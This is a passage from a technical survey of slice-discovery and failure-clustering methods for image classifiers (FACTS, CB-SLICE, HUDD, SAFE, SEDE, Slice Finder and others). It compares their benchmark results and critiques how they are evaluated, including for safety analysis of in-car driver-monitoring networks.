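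GH-ESD's precision-at-10 was 0.73 for detection, compared with 0.31 and 0.28 for two earlier methods that the researchers adapted to the task. For segmentation, GH-ESD scored 0.81 and found a match for every weakness except surfboards on land.

These scores don't measure whether the phrase is right, as some of the individual results make clear.

| What the model got wrong | GH-ESD's best phrase | Precision-at-10 |
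|---|---|---|
| Missed people in cars | "out of focus person" | 0.9 |
| Drew too large an outline around partly hidden airplanes | "airplanes with custom paint jobs" | 0.9 |
| Missed open books | "an open book" | 0.9 |
| Missed vases without flowers or plants | "Vase with no flower or plants inside" | 0.5 |
| Mistook strollers for bicycles | "folding bicycle" | 0.2 |

A developer who read "out of focus person" would collect blurry photos, although the experts had defined the weakness as people in cars. The phrase for empty vases was exactly right but scored much lower. The benchmark's design may help wrong phrases score well. Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the defined weaknesses with the correct answer, so people in cars are the only people the detectors still miss. A phrase can therefore score well by picking out missed people of any kind. On real data, the other errors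 would remain, and the same phrase might do much worse.

The researchers also used one discovered slice to improve a bicycle detector. They retrained it with extra weight on photos likely to show a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Its average precision on bicycles, a standard detection score out of 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining. But the retraining that used the slice also had a learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, five times as high as that of ordinary retraining. Some of the improvement may have come from the higher learning rate.

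GH-ESD can find only weaknesses for which it generates a phrase, and Zhang and colleagues say it is hard to assess whether these phrases are complete. It also relies on the image-and-text model to judge what fits each phrase, and small changes to the question affect the results. On part of the benchmark, the average score was 0.47 with a yes-or-no question, 0.23 when the question asked for a number instead, and 0.18 when "not sure" was added as a third answer. Unlike the trend test, a regression class needs a firm boundary between members and non-members, so a tester would have to choose a minimum matching score and save it with the phrase and the version of the image-and-text model.

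## Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift: recovering groups created by spurious correlations

Researchers often test slice discovery methods on image datasets that contain a spurious correlation, such as one between the background and the label. The methods should find the groups of images that break this correlation, such as land birds on water.

### Three datasets and their failure groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of land (bamboo or broadleaf forest) or water (ocean or lake). Only 184 of the 4,795 training images show land birds on water, and 56 show water birds on land. An ordinary network classified every training image correctly, but it classified only 60.0% of new images correctly in the combination of bird and background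 where it did worst.

The usual CelebA task is to detect blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network whose accuracy on new photos averaged 94.8% but was 41.1% on its worst group.

Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, used existing annotations to sort a photo collection into 12,868 sets by class and context. The photos show real scenes, unlike the pasted birds in Waterbirds. Slice discovery papers use a small part of MetaShift, in which a network has to tell cats from dogs. In the version Konforti and colleagues used for CB-SLICE, 745 of the training cats are indoors and 150 outdoors, and the numbers are reversed for dogs. Their ordinary network was about 96% accurate on indoor cats and outdoor dogs, 76% on indoor dogs and 68% on outdoor cats.

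These groups are convenient because the datasets record both the label and the misleading feature, so anyone can look up which images belong to each group. But the groups result from only one of the three common causes of weak slices, and each is a simple combination of two recorded features. Anyone who designs a method also knows beforehand which groups it should find.

Results on one of these datasets may not carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared how eight benchmarks ranked 22 methods for repairing models. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings. The methods performed similarly on MetaShift, where their worst-group accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 14 on CelebA. The paper didn't test slice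 discovery, but a slice discovery method that does well on Waterbirds can also do badly on NICO++.

### FACTS: strengthening the correlation before clustering

An ordinary network learns something about birds as well as backgrounds, so its features may not fully separate the mismatched images from the rest. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses three steps to train a second model that relies more heavily on the misleading feature.

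1. Train the model with a strong penalty on large weights. The penalty limits how complicated a rule the model can learn, and "forest means land bird" is simpler than a rule about beaks and feet.
2. Within each class, fit a Gaussian mixture to the CLIP embeddings and the second model's raw scores for each label.
3. Rank the resulting slices by accuracy, lowest first, and show the user the top images from each.

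FACTS chooses the penalty strength that makes the model's probability for the correct label vary most within a class. Suppose 95 of 100 land birds are on land. An ordinary network might give the correct label a probability of 0.95 for those birds and 0.85 for the five on water, a variance of about 0.0005. A heavily penalised network might give 0.95 and 0.05, a variance of about 0.038. FACTS would choose the heavier penalty because it separates the five birds on water more clearly from the rest.

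FACTS and Domino both had a precision-at-10 of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. FACTS did better on a version of NICO++ with six kinds of object in six settings. Each kind usually appears in one setting, which leaves five mismatched groups per kind and 30 in all. With a 95% correlation, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino 0.27. Using an ordinary model's scores in the clustering step lowered FACTS's score to 0.36, so most of its advantage came from strengthening the correlation. Even so, FACTS's best-matching slices recovered only about a third of each group on average.

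Yenamandra and colleagues measured a perfect score for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53, but the two teams used different mixes of images. Yenamandra and colleagues used the official test set. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists its group sizes, and land birds on water make up 39% of the images and water birds on land 11%. Konforti and colleagues redrew their validation set to match the training data, which cut these shares to 4% and 1%. Their version is closer to what a developer would face, since nobody can balance a test set for a weakness they haven't found. The teams also trained different networks, so the mix may not explain the whole difference.

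FACTS finds images that break a correlation, but the model under test may classify some of them correctly. Yenamandra and colleagues show several that an ordinary network got right. They consider finding such images useful, because a network may have memorised a rare group without learning to recognise it. A tester still has to measure the deployed model's error rate on each slice. FACTS also assumes that each image has at most one misleading feature, and it doesn't look for weaknesses caused by wrong labels.

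### Bias-to-Text: keywords from captions

A slice found by clustering still needs a name. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) starts with words instead. Its method, Bias-to-Text, captions the images in one class that a model misclassified and extracts common keywords from the captions. It then uses CLIP to measure how well each keyword matches the misclassified images, and subtracts how well it matches the correctly classified ones.

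The subtraction removes words that describe the whole class. For water birds, "bird" scored close to zero, while "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" 2.27. For blond people, "man" scored 1.06. CLIP can also use these keywords to sort other images, by checking whether a photo matches "a photo of a bird in the forest", without using the tested model. When Kim and colleagues sorted the training images this way and retrained the model, accuracy on the worst group of bird images reached 90.7%, about the same as the 89.9% they report for retraining with the true groups.

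Captioning models can easily describe the forests in Waterbirds, but Kim and colleagues warn that such models may produce uninformative captions for medical or satellite images.

### Measuring coherence on a neighbour graph

To measure coherence without labelled slices, Yu and colleagues link each image to its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, and count the links that stay inside the slice $S$:

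$$\mathrm{compactness}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the ten nearest neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. The result runs from 0 to 10. A value of 8 means that, on average, eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours are also in the slice.

To check the measure, Yu and colleagues compared broad groups with narrower ones inside them, using samples of equal size. Compactness rose from 0.07 for all CelebA photos to 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women. Variance, a more obvious measure, sometimes gave the wrong order. It was higher, for example, for blond men than for all blond people, although blond men have more in common.

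Their slice discovery method, MCSD, searches directly for a group with high loss and high compactness. It gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on image $i$, $\lambda$ sets the importance of the links, and the weights can't add up to more than a fixed share of the dataset. Suppose the slice can hold three images and $\lambda = 1$. Three unrelated errors with a loss of 2 each score 6. Three errors with a loss of 1 each, all of them neighbours of one another, score 3 for loss and 6 for their links, so MCSD picks them. If $\lambda$ were 0.25, they would score only 4.5 and the unrelated errors would win.

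Among blond people in CelebA, the tested model was 33.8% accurate on MCSD's slice and about as accurate on Domino's. MCSD's slice had a compactness of 8.09, compared with 6.07 for Domino's. All the sample images that Yu and colleagues show from MCSD's slice are of men, compared with just over half of those from Domino's. Among people who weren't blond, MCSD found women in vintage-looking photos, a group that CelebA's attributes don't describe. The model was 75.7% accurate on them and 98.2% accurate on all people without blond hair.

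MCSD leads in compactness partly because it directly maximises compactness. But it also beat Domino on the Domino benchmark, which uses labelled groups. As in the user study, a coherent slice doesn't guarantee that a person will describe the model's weakness correctly.

Yu and colleagues measured these accuracies on new photos, after training a small classifier to recognise members of the slice from their embeddings. The accuracy depends heavily on how large they allowed the slice to be. Accuracy on the slice of blond people was 19.2% when it held 1% of the images and 67.7% when it held 30%. Two slices that look equally coherent may therefore have very different error rates because one is larger.

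The name "blond men" helped Yu and colleagues repair the model. When they added more photos of blond men to the training data, along with the photos from the vintage slice, accuracy on the worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%. Adding the same number of random photos raised it only to 42.4%. They found the blond men using CelebA's recorded attributes, so this result doesn't test how well MCSD's own classifier identifies them.

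### CB-SLICE: clustering errors by named concepts

The names produced by CLIP or a captioning model describe the images, but they may be unrelated to why the tested model failed. Konforti and colleagues try to fix this problem with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts from the image and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A wrong label must therefore come from a wrongly predicted concept or from the way the model combines the concepts. For Waterbirds, the concepts are 112 descriptions of the bird, such as "medium size" and "black bill", and four backgrounds.

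CB-SLICE begins by finding the concepts that most affect the label on misclassified images. For each concept $i$, it calculates

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{i \to 0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{i \to 1} \,\|\, \hat y).$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, $\hat y$ gives the predicted label probabilities, and $\hat y_{i \to 0}$ and $\hat y_{i \to 1}$ give those probabilities with the concept set to absent and present, respectively. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

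Suppose the model is 80% sure that a bird is medium-sized, treats the concept as present, and gives "water bird" a probability of 0.7. Setting the concept to present changes nothing. Setting it to absent lowers the probability of "water bird" to 0.2, a divergence of 0.53. The model gives the concept a 20% chance of being absent, so the concept scores 0.2 × 0.53 = 0.11. A concept that hardly affects the label scores close to zero. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the top ten concepts per class. A concept can rank high even if the model predicts it correctly, because the score measures only its influence on the label.

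CB-SLICE then fits a Gaussian mixture to the misclassified images, using the model's confidence in each of these concepts. Two additional terms favour slices whose members share both their true and their predicted concepts, such as small birds that the model classified as medium-sized.

To name a slice, CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and checks how much this shifts images out of the slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or wrongly predicted. If the model predicted all the keyword concepts correctly, the fault lies in how it combines them, often because the combination was rare in training. In a test where a model adds two handwritten digits, one slice contained pairs in which the model had misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2, a weakness that Konforti and colleagues had not deliberately introduced.

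The table shows precision-at-10 followed by purity, averaged over the known groups in each dataset. HiBug2 searches combinations of named attributes, and K-means clusters the features without using the errors.

| Dataset and model | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary network | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 | – |
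| Waterbirds, concept model | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA, ordinary network | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.20 | – |
| CelebA, concept model | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift, ordinary network | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.13 | – |
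| MetaShift, concept model | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.91 / 0.86 |

These concept models learned the concepts and the label jointly. Konforti and colleagues also trained versions that learned the concepts first. The results were similar, except that GEORGE matched CB-SLICE's precision-at-10 on MetaShift.

In the CelebA rows, the task is to tell men from women, and one known group is blond men. The ordinary network was 95.6% accurate on them and 98.9% on other men, a gap far below the 10 points that Eyuboglu and colleagues required. The paper describes the other group as women with heavy makeup. This is probably a mistake, because its accuracy figures divide women by lipstick, and the concept model was much less accurate on those who weren't wearing any (70.7%, compared with 98.2% for those who were).

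### What purity adds to precision-at-10

A user who looked at the top ten images in Domino's best-matching slices for the ordinary Waterbirds network might correctly guess the network's weakness. But purity was only 0.05, so a user who used a whole slice as a test set would mostly be testing the network on birds from other groups.

Much of the gap between the two scores comes from the number of slices. Konforti and colleagues chose the number for Domino with a standard measure of how well clusters separate, which gave four slices for 3,696 images, or 924 per slice on average. The images include 155 land birds on water and 44 water birds on land. An average-sized slice would therefore be only 17% pure if it held all the land birds on water, and 5% pure if it held all the water birds on land. With Domino's default of 25 clusters, purity could have been much higher.

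CB-SLICE has an advantage because it clusters only errors. The group sizes and accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report imply roughly these numbers for the joint concept model:

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 2,722 | 99.7% | 8 |
| Land birds on water | 155 | 80.6% | 30 |
| Water birds on land | 44 | 63.6% | 16 |
| Water birds on water | 775 | 94.7% | 41 |

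On average, each of the two known groups makes up about 3% of the images but 24% of the errors. Sorting the errors by correct label, without any clustering, would give one group that is 79% land birds on water and another that is 28% water birds on land. Their average purity would be about 0.53, well above Domino's 0.24 on the same model. CB-SLICE does better, at 0.76, but 0.53 is a fairer baseline for it than Domino's score.

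CB-SLICE divided these errors, about 95 in all, into ten slices, so the average slice had fewer than ten members. At that size, precision-at-10 and purity measure nearly the same thing, which helps explain why CB-SLICE's two scores are so close. Small slices generally score higher on purity. Konforti and colleagues defend this by arguing that a known group may contain several distinct weaknesses, but a method can have high purity and still miss most of a group.

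Neither score increases when a method finds something outside the known groups. Water birds on water account for 41 of the errors, more than any other group, even though the background should help the model classify them. Konforti and colleagues examined some slices that matched no known group, but only by eye.

Each dataset has only a training and a validation split, so Konforti and colleagues apparently scored the slices on the same images they used to form them.

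### Why CB-SLICE needs a concept model

CB-SLICE needs a model built around named concepts, because the layers of an ordinary network don't contain a value for a concept such as "medium size" that a tester can read or change. It normally also needs a concept label for every training image. For MetaShift, Konforti and colleagues had CLIP assign those labels. CB-SLICE can't name the feature behind a weakness if the list of concepts leaves that feature out.

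A developer could train a concept model just for debugging, but it might not fail on the same images as the deployed network. On MetaShift, the ordinary network was right on 68% of outdoor cats, while the joint concept model was right on only 38%. The concept model was also much worse on blond men, at 69.8% compared with 95.6% for the ordinary network. Konforti and colleagues point out that a concept model can use an existing network's features, which may narrow the difference. The developer would still need to check each slice on the deployed model.

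### Land birds on water

The joint concept model misclassified 19.4% of land birds on water and 0.3% of land birds on land, so the background affects how often it fails. But the background alone doesn't decide whether it fails, since the model was right on most land birds on water, and the known group is therefore broader than the model's weakness.

One of CB-SLICE's slices suggests a narrower description. It contained land birds that the model had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized in the dataset are water birds, as are almost all of the medium-sized birds on a lake. A land bird that looks medium-sized and appears on a lake therefore has two features that wrongly suggest a water bird.

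This explanation is plausible, but a slice containing only errors can't confirm it. Suppose the model judged 40 of the 155 land birds on water to be medium-sized. If it misclassified 24 of those 40 (60%) and only 6 of the other 115 (5%), the narrower description would be right. If it misclassified about 19% of both groups, size would not explain the errors. Konforti and colleagues don't report this comparison.

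*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also suggests that these groups are mixed. It changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the training methods it compared then did notably worse on their worst group. The accuracy of one fell by about 34.7%. The same model can therefore get a different result on a test class of "land birds on water" when the species in it change.

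The narrower group is harder to use as a regression class because membership depends on the model's estimate of size and can change when the model is updated. A tester could fix the membership by using the recorded size and background instead, but the class would then exclude small land birds that the model mistakes for medium-sized ones. Keeping all 155 land birds on water avoids this problem and retains the 125 that the model classified correctly, which a tester needs to detect negative flips.

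## Car-sensing networks: clustering failures for safety analysis

CB-SLICE clusters only the images that a model gets wrong. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg have used the same approach since 2020, in work with the car-sensor maker IEE. They test networks that estimate where a driver is looking, how they are holding their head, whether their eyes are closed, and who or what is in each seat. Their methods group failing images into root-cause clusters, in which the images seem to fail for the same reason.

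### What a safety analysis needs

Suppose a camera checks the back seats of a parked car for a child left behind, and the network sometimes mistakes a bag in a child seat for a child. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to explain what engineers do with a cluster. The engineers look at some of its images and notice that they all show a bag in a child seat. They then estimate how often this happens and how much harm it could do, and work out what they can do about it. Bags in child seats may be very common, but mistaking them for children causes false alarms rather than injuries. Failing to notice a driver looking away from the road is more dangerous. The engineers could retrain the network on more images of child seats with objects in them, or add a radar sensor if that doesn't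 work.

Car suppliers need this kind of analysis to comply with ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, two safety standards for road vehicles. According to Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, a supplier has to identify the conditions that could make a component unsafe, plan countermeasures, and show that those conditions are unlikely to occur. Engineers remain liable for dangerous situations missing from the test set, so high overall accuracy isn't enough. Rare situations are also easy to miss. A simulator that spreads head angles evenly between far left and far right, for example, produces very few heads at either extreme. A gaze network could do very well on these images and still fail whenever the driver's head is turned so far that one eye is barely visible.

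Engineers usually look for such conditions by going through the failing images one by one. IEE's gaze network had 5,371 of them.

### HUDD: grouping failures by the neurons behind them

Fahmy and colleagues' method, HUDD, groups failing images by how much each neuron contributed to the network's output.

1. For each failing image, HUDD takes the network's output score and passes it back through the layers. Each neuron receives a share, called its relevance. The relevance values in one layer form a heatmap.
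2. For each layer, HUDD measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps.
3. Each image starts as its own cluster. HUDD repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters, and chooses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting brings little benefit.
4. HUDD repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

The relevance of neuron $i$ is

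$$R_i = \sum_l \frac{z_{il}}{\sum_k z_{kl}}\, R_l,$$

where $R_l$ is the relevance of neuron $l$ in the next layer and $z_{il}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to it. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to it, they receive 0.6 and 0.2.

Photos of bags in two different cars may have few pixels in common, but their heatmaps should be similar if the same neurons led the network to report a child in both.

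HUDD sorted the 5,371 gaze failures into 16 clusters. In one, the pupils were barely visible. In another, the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions, such as "top centre" and "top right". A third showed eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no category. More training images can help with gazes near a boundary, and Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) suggest in *HUDD* that a second camera at a different angle might help too. Neither would help with eyes looking straight ahead, which need a new category.

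A simulator generated the eye and head images, so the researchers knew the settings used for each one. They checked whether the images in each cluster shared a setting that was likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle near a boundary. This was true of 87% of the gaze clusters and 88% of the head-pose clusters, but only 57% of the clusters for the drowsiness network, which detects closed eyes. Some of the remaining drowsiness clusters showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which no simulator setting controls.

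### SAFE: grouping failures by appearance

HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, which a company may not have if it bought the network from a supplier. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces SAFE, which replaces the heatmaps with features from VGG-16, a general-purpose network trained on ImageNet. SAFE extracts 512 numbers from each failing image, compresses them to 256, and clusters the results with the DBSCAN algorithm.

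DBSCAN finds dense regions using two settings, a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. An image with at least that many neighbours within that distance is a core point. Core points that lie within the distance of one another join the same cluster, along with their other neighbours. The algorithm leaves out the remaining images as noise. Unlike k-means, it can find clusters of any shape and doesn't require the number of clusters in advance.

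The minimum number of neighbours affects whether DBSCAN groups rare failures into a cluster. Attaoui and colleagues show a cluster of ten images in which the eye is in an unusual position. With a minimum above ten, DBSCAN would have treated these images as noise, and an engineer who looked only at the clusters would have missed them. SAFE uses the minimum that gives the best-separated clusters, regardless of how dangerous a rare failure might be.

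The researchers listed simulator settings that they expected to cause errors, then counted how many of those settings the clusters covered. SAFE's clusters covered 92% for gaze, 80% for head pose and 64% for drowsiness, compared with 71%, 60% and 50% for HUDD. SAFE was also much faster. For the gaze network, it took about three minutes to extract the features, while HUDD took 65 minutes to compute the heatmaps.

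The results on real photos are harder to judge. For a network that detects eyeglasses in celebrity photos, SAFE sorted about 800 failures into two clusters. An engineer would learn little from these unless the network had only two weaknesses. The only information SAFE takes from the tested network is the list of failures, so the images in a cluster may look alike for reasons unrelated to the error. For example, SAFE could group seat photos on which a network fails by the colour of the upholstery.

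### Are five images enough?

To find out how many images an analyst needs to see, Attaoui and colleagues showed 19 PhD students random images from SAFE's clusters and asked what the images had in common. Each student saw 5 images from one cluster, 10 from another and 15 from a third. The share of students who chose the right answer was 89% with 5 images, 84% with 10 and 74% with 15.

These differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers suggest that a larger sample of a cluster's images may be more confusing because it is more likely to include one that doesn't fit. If 95% of a cluster's images share a cause, five random images will all share it 77% of the time, and fifteen only 46%.

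However, the students chose their answers from a list, which engineers analysing a new failure don't have. In the user study with COCO photos, people had to write their own descriptions and were often wrong. A cause can also combine two conditions. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues warn in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) that an engineer might notice that the faces in a cluster all turn left but miss that the light also comes from a particular angle.

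### A comparison of 99 pipelines

HUDD and SAFE each combine a way of describing images with a clustering algorithm, and other combinations might work better. In a 2023 study, Attaoui and colleagues tested 99 combinations, using 11 ways of describing an image, three options for reducing dimensions, and three clustering algorithms. Eight of the 11 descriptions came from four general-purpose networks, each used with and without extra training on the car images (fine-tuning). The other three were two kinds of heatmap and an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to compress images.

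The comparison covered six networks, for gaze, drowsiness, head pose, seat occupancy, steering angle and the position of other cars. To know the true causes of failure, the researchers took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them until it failed. They blurred or darkened the images, added noise, or shrank them inside a black frame. For head pose they also drew masks, glasses or a hand over the face, and for seat occupancy they added objects the network had never seen, such as a handbag or a washing machine. This gave 29 combinations of network and cause. Each network's test set also included some of its ordinary failures.

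The general-purpose networks worked best without fine-tuning. Their clusters had a median purity of 80%, compared with 65% for the heatmaps and the autoencoder, and 40% or less after fine-tuning. Attaoui and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on images without the added defects, so the networks probably lost features that help to recognise blur or a strange object. HUDD, which uses heatmaps, may separate two failures caused by blur, because a blurred face with a shadow on the mouth can activate different neurons from one with a shadow on the eyes.

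UMAP, which GEORGE uses to compress features, worked especially well with DBSCAN. The table compares three such pipelines with one that uses k-means. A cause counts as rare if it accounts for less than 18% of the failing images in a test set.

| Pipeline | Purity | Causes covered, out of 29 | Share of rare causes covered | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 85% | 174 |
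| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 71% | 179 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 82% | 161 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, k-means | 91.0% | 20 | 46% | 24 |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend the pipeline with VGG-16, which covered an average of 96.7% of the failure causes across the six networks. ResNet-50 gave slightly purer clusters and Inception-V3 covered every cause, but the team chose VGG-16 for its results on rare causes, which matter in safety work. It covered causes that accounted for 5% to 10% of the failures about 90% of the time, with a purity above 70%. No pipeline did well on causes that accounted for less than 5%. VGG-16's advantage over Inception-V3 on rare causes was not statistically significant, so there is little reason to prefer one to the other.

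The VGG-16 pipeline produced about six clusters for each cause it covered. The researchers estimate that it saves 91% of the effort of inspecting every image, but they assume that inspecting a whole cluster takes no longer than inspecting one image. An analyst who looked at five images from each of the 174 clusters would see up to 870 of the roughly 2,000 altered images, which would save about 56% of the effort.

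### Why the scores are higher than on photographs

Plumb and colleagues compared four methods on COCO photos, and the best covered 48% of the planted blindspots. Coverage of 28 of 29 causes is far higher, but that task was much easier.

Most of the added defects are visible at a glance and change the whole image. A general-purpose network can separate dark images from blurred ones more easily than elephants with people from elephants alone. The seat network had the lowest scores, with a purity of 79.7% and one of its five causes missed. This may be partly because a handbag and a washing machine look less alike than two blurred photos.

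Like CB-SLICE, the pipelines had the advantage of receiving only failing images. In the main comparison, each cause had the same number of images. The seat network's set contained 30 images for each of the five causes and 30 ordinary failures, so the pipelines had to separate six groups of equal size.

Finally, the rule for covering a cause was lenient. A cause counted as covered if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in any one cluster, however small. If 30 failing images showed a strange object and three of them formed their own cluster, the cause would be covered. Under SpotCheck's rule, the matching groups would have to contain at least 24 of the 30.

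Attaoui and colleagues also tested the pipelines on natural failures of the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks. The VGG-16 pipeline covered every cause, with a purity of 87%. Clustering HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN gave the highest purity, 92%, but covered only 91% of the causes. The tested network's own representation may therefore be more useful for natural failures than the results with added defects suggest.

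These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers had to guess the causes from the simulator settings, and they counted a cluster as covering its most common cause even if that cause was not in the majority. For the drowsiness network, 279 of the 283 failing images were in one category, "unrealistic" eyes, so even a random group of them would be about 99% pure.

### What is missing without the successes

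A safety analysis needs an error rate, and a root-cause cluster doesn't give one, just as the slice of 20 zebra failures didn't. If 2% of child seats have a bag in them, a 50% error rate on those seats means a false alarm for 1% of all child seats, and a 5% error rate means 0.1%.

Without successes to compare against, it is also hard to decide whether a new image belongs to a cluster. HUDD assigns each new image to the cluster with the nearest failing image, but Fahmy and colleagues point out that this puts every image in a cluster, even those the network handles correctly. HUDD therefore sets a quota for each cluster and accepts only the closest images. The quotas assume that the new images fail as often as the old ones and for the same reasons. If none of the new images showed a bag, HUDD would still fill the bag cluster's quota with images of other seats.

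These quotas are good enough for choosing images to label and use for retraining. The researchers compared HUDD and SAFE with two baselines that label a similar number of randomly chosen images. One retrains on all these images and the other only on those the network got wrong. The table shows each network's accuracy in percent.

| Network | Before | Better baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
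| Gaze | 96.0 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Drowsiness | 88.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| Head pose | 44.1 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| Face landmarks | 45.0 | 73.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 |
| Traffic signs | 81.7 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.1 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The gains over the original networks reach 34 points, but most of the improvement comes from having more training data. The head-pose network, for example, was originally trained on only six simulated faces, and the new images added two more. Choosing images with HUDD's clusters beat the better baseline by 0.3 to 2.1 points, and choosing them with SAFE's beat it by about 0.5 to 5.3.

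Even these smaller gains might be smaller still on a fresh test set, because both methods clustered failures from the test set and chose new images that resembled them, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same set. To check whether retraining fixed a particular cluster, engineers would have to retest it separately.

### SEDE: from a cluster to a written rule

SEDE, a method from Fahmy and colleagues, uses a simulator to generate the missing successes, meaning images that the network handles correctly. IEE already trains its networks on simulated images before fine-tuning them on real ones, so a suitable simulator exists. SEDE starts with a HUDD cluster of real failing images and runs three searches over the simulator's settings.

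1. It looks for varied images whose heatmaps place them inside the cluster.
2. For each of these, it looks for a similar image, also inside the cluster, on which the network fails.
3. For each failing image, it looks for the most similar image that the network gets right.

A rule-learning algorithm called PART then compares the settings of the failing and passing images. Including passing images that are very similar to the failing ones helps it find where failures begin. In an example for head pose, PART produced five rules, which apply in order:

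1. If the head turns left by more than 50.34°, the network fails.
2. If it turns left by less than 13.34°, the network is correct.
3. If it tilts by more than 60° and turns left by more than 30°, the network fails.
4. If it tilts by 60° or less, the network is correct.
5. In all other cases, the network fails.

If a head turns left by 40° and tilts by 20°, the fourth rule applies, so the network should get it right. If the tilt is 70° instead, the third rule applies and the network should fail.

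PART leaves out features that the failing and passing images share, because they don't help to separate the two groups. If every head in the cluster looks up, for example, the heads in the similar passing images probably do too. SEDE therefore adds the range of each missing setting, such as "looks up by more than 10°". With these ranges added, the whole list means that the network fails when the driver looks up by more than 10° and either turns left by more than 50.34°, or turns left by at least 13.34° and tilts by more than 60°.

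Engineers can use this rule to generate new images and measure how often the network fails on them. Fahmy and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by up to 80% in the regions their rules described, and that retraining on images from those regions raised accuracy by up to 18 points. Engineers can also estimate how often drivers hold their heads this way and check whether the position falls within the system's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it should work.

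The error rate was measured on simulated drivers, and real ones may differ. SEDE can describe only what the simulator controls. It could not write a rule about a bag in a child seat unless the simulator could put one there, and it would have no simulator setting to describe the almond-shaped eyes in HUDD's drowsiness clusters.

Applying the rule to a real photo requires knowing the angles of the driver's head. A tester who wants to keep the rule as a regression class would have to get those angles from a separate sensor or a human annotator, not from the network under test.

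## From census tables to pedestrians: searching combinations of named attributes

SEDE can produce a rule about head angles because the simulator records the angles for every image. Tables of people have the same advantage, since their columns describe each row. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, a tool that searches combinations of column values for groups on which a model does badly.

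### Slice Finder on census data

Chung and colleagues trained a classifier on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured its performance by log loss, which is 0 for a perfect model and 0.69 for one that always gives each answer a probability of 50%.

| Group | People | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
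| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professionals | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The effect size compares a group $S$ with everyone outside it, $S'$:

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\bar\ell_S - \bar\ell_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}},$$

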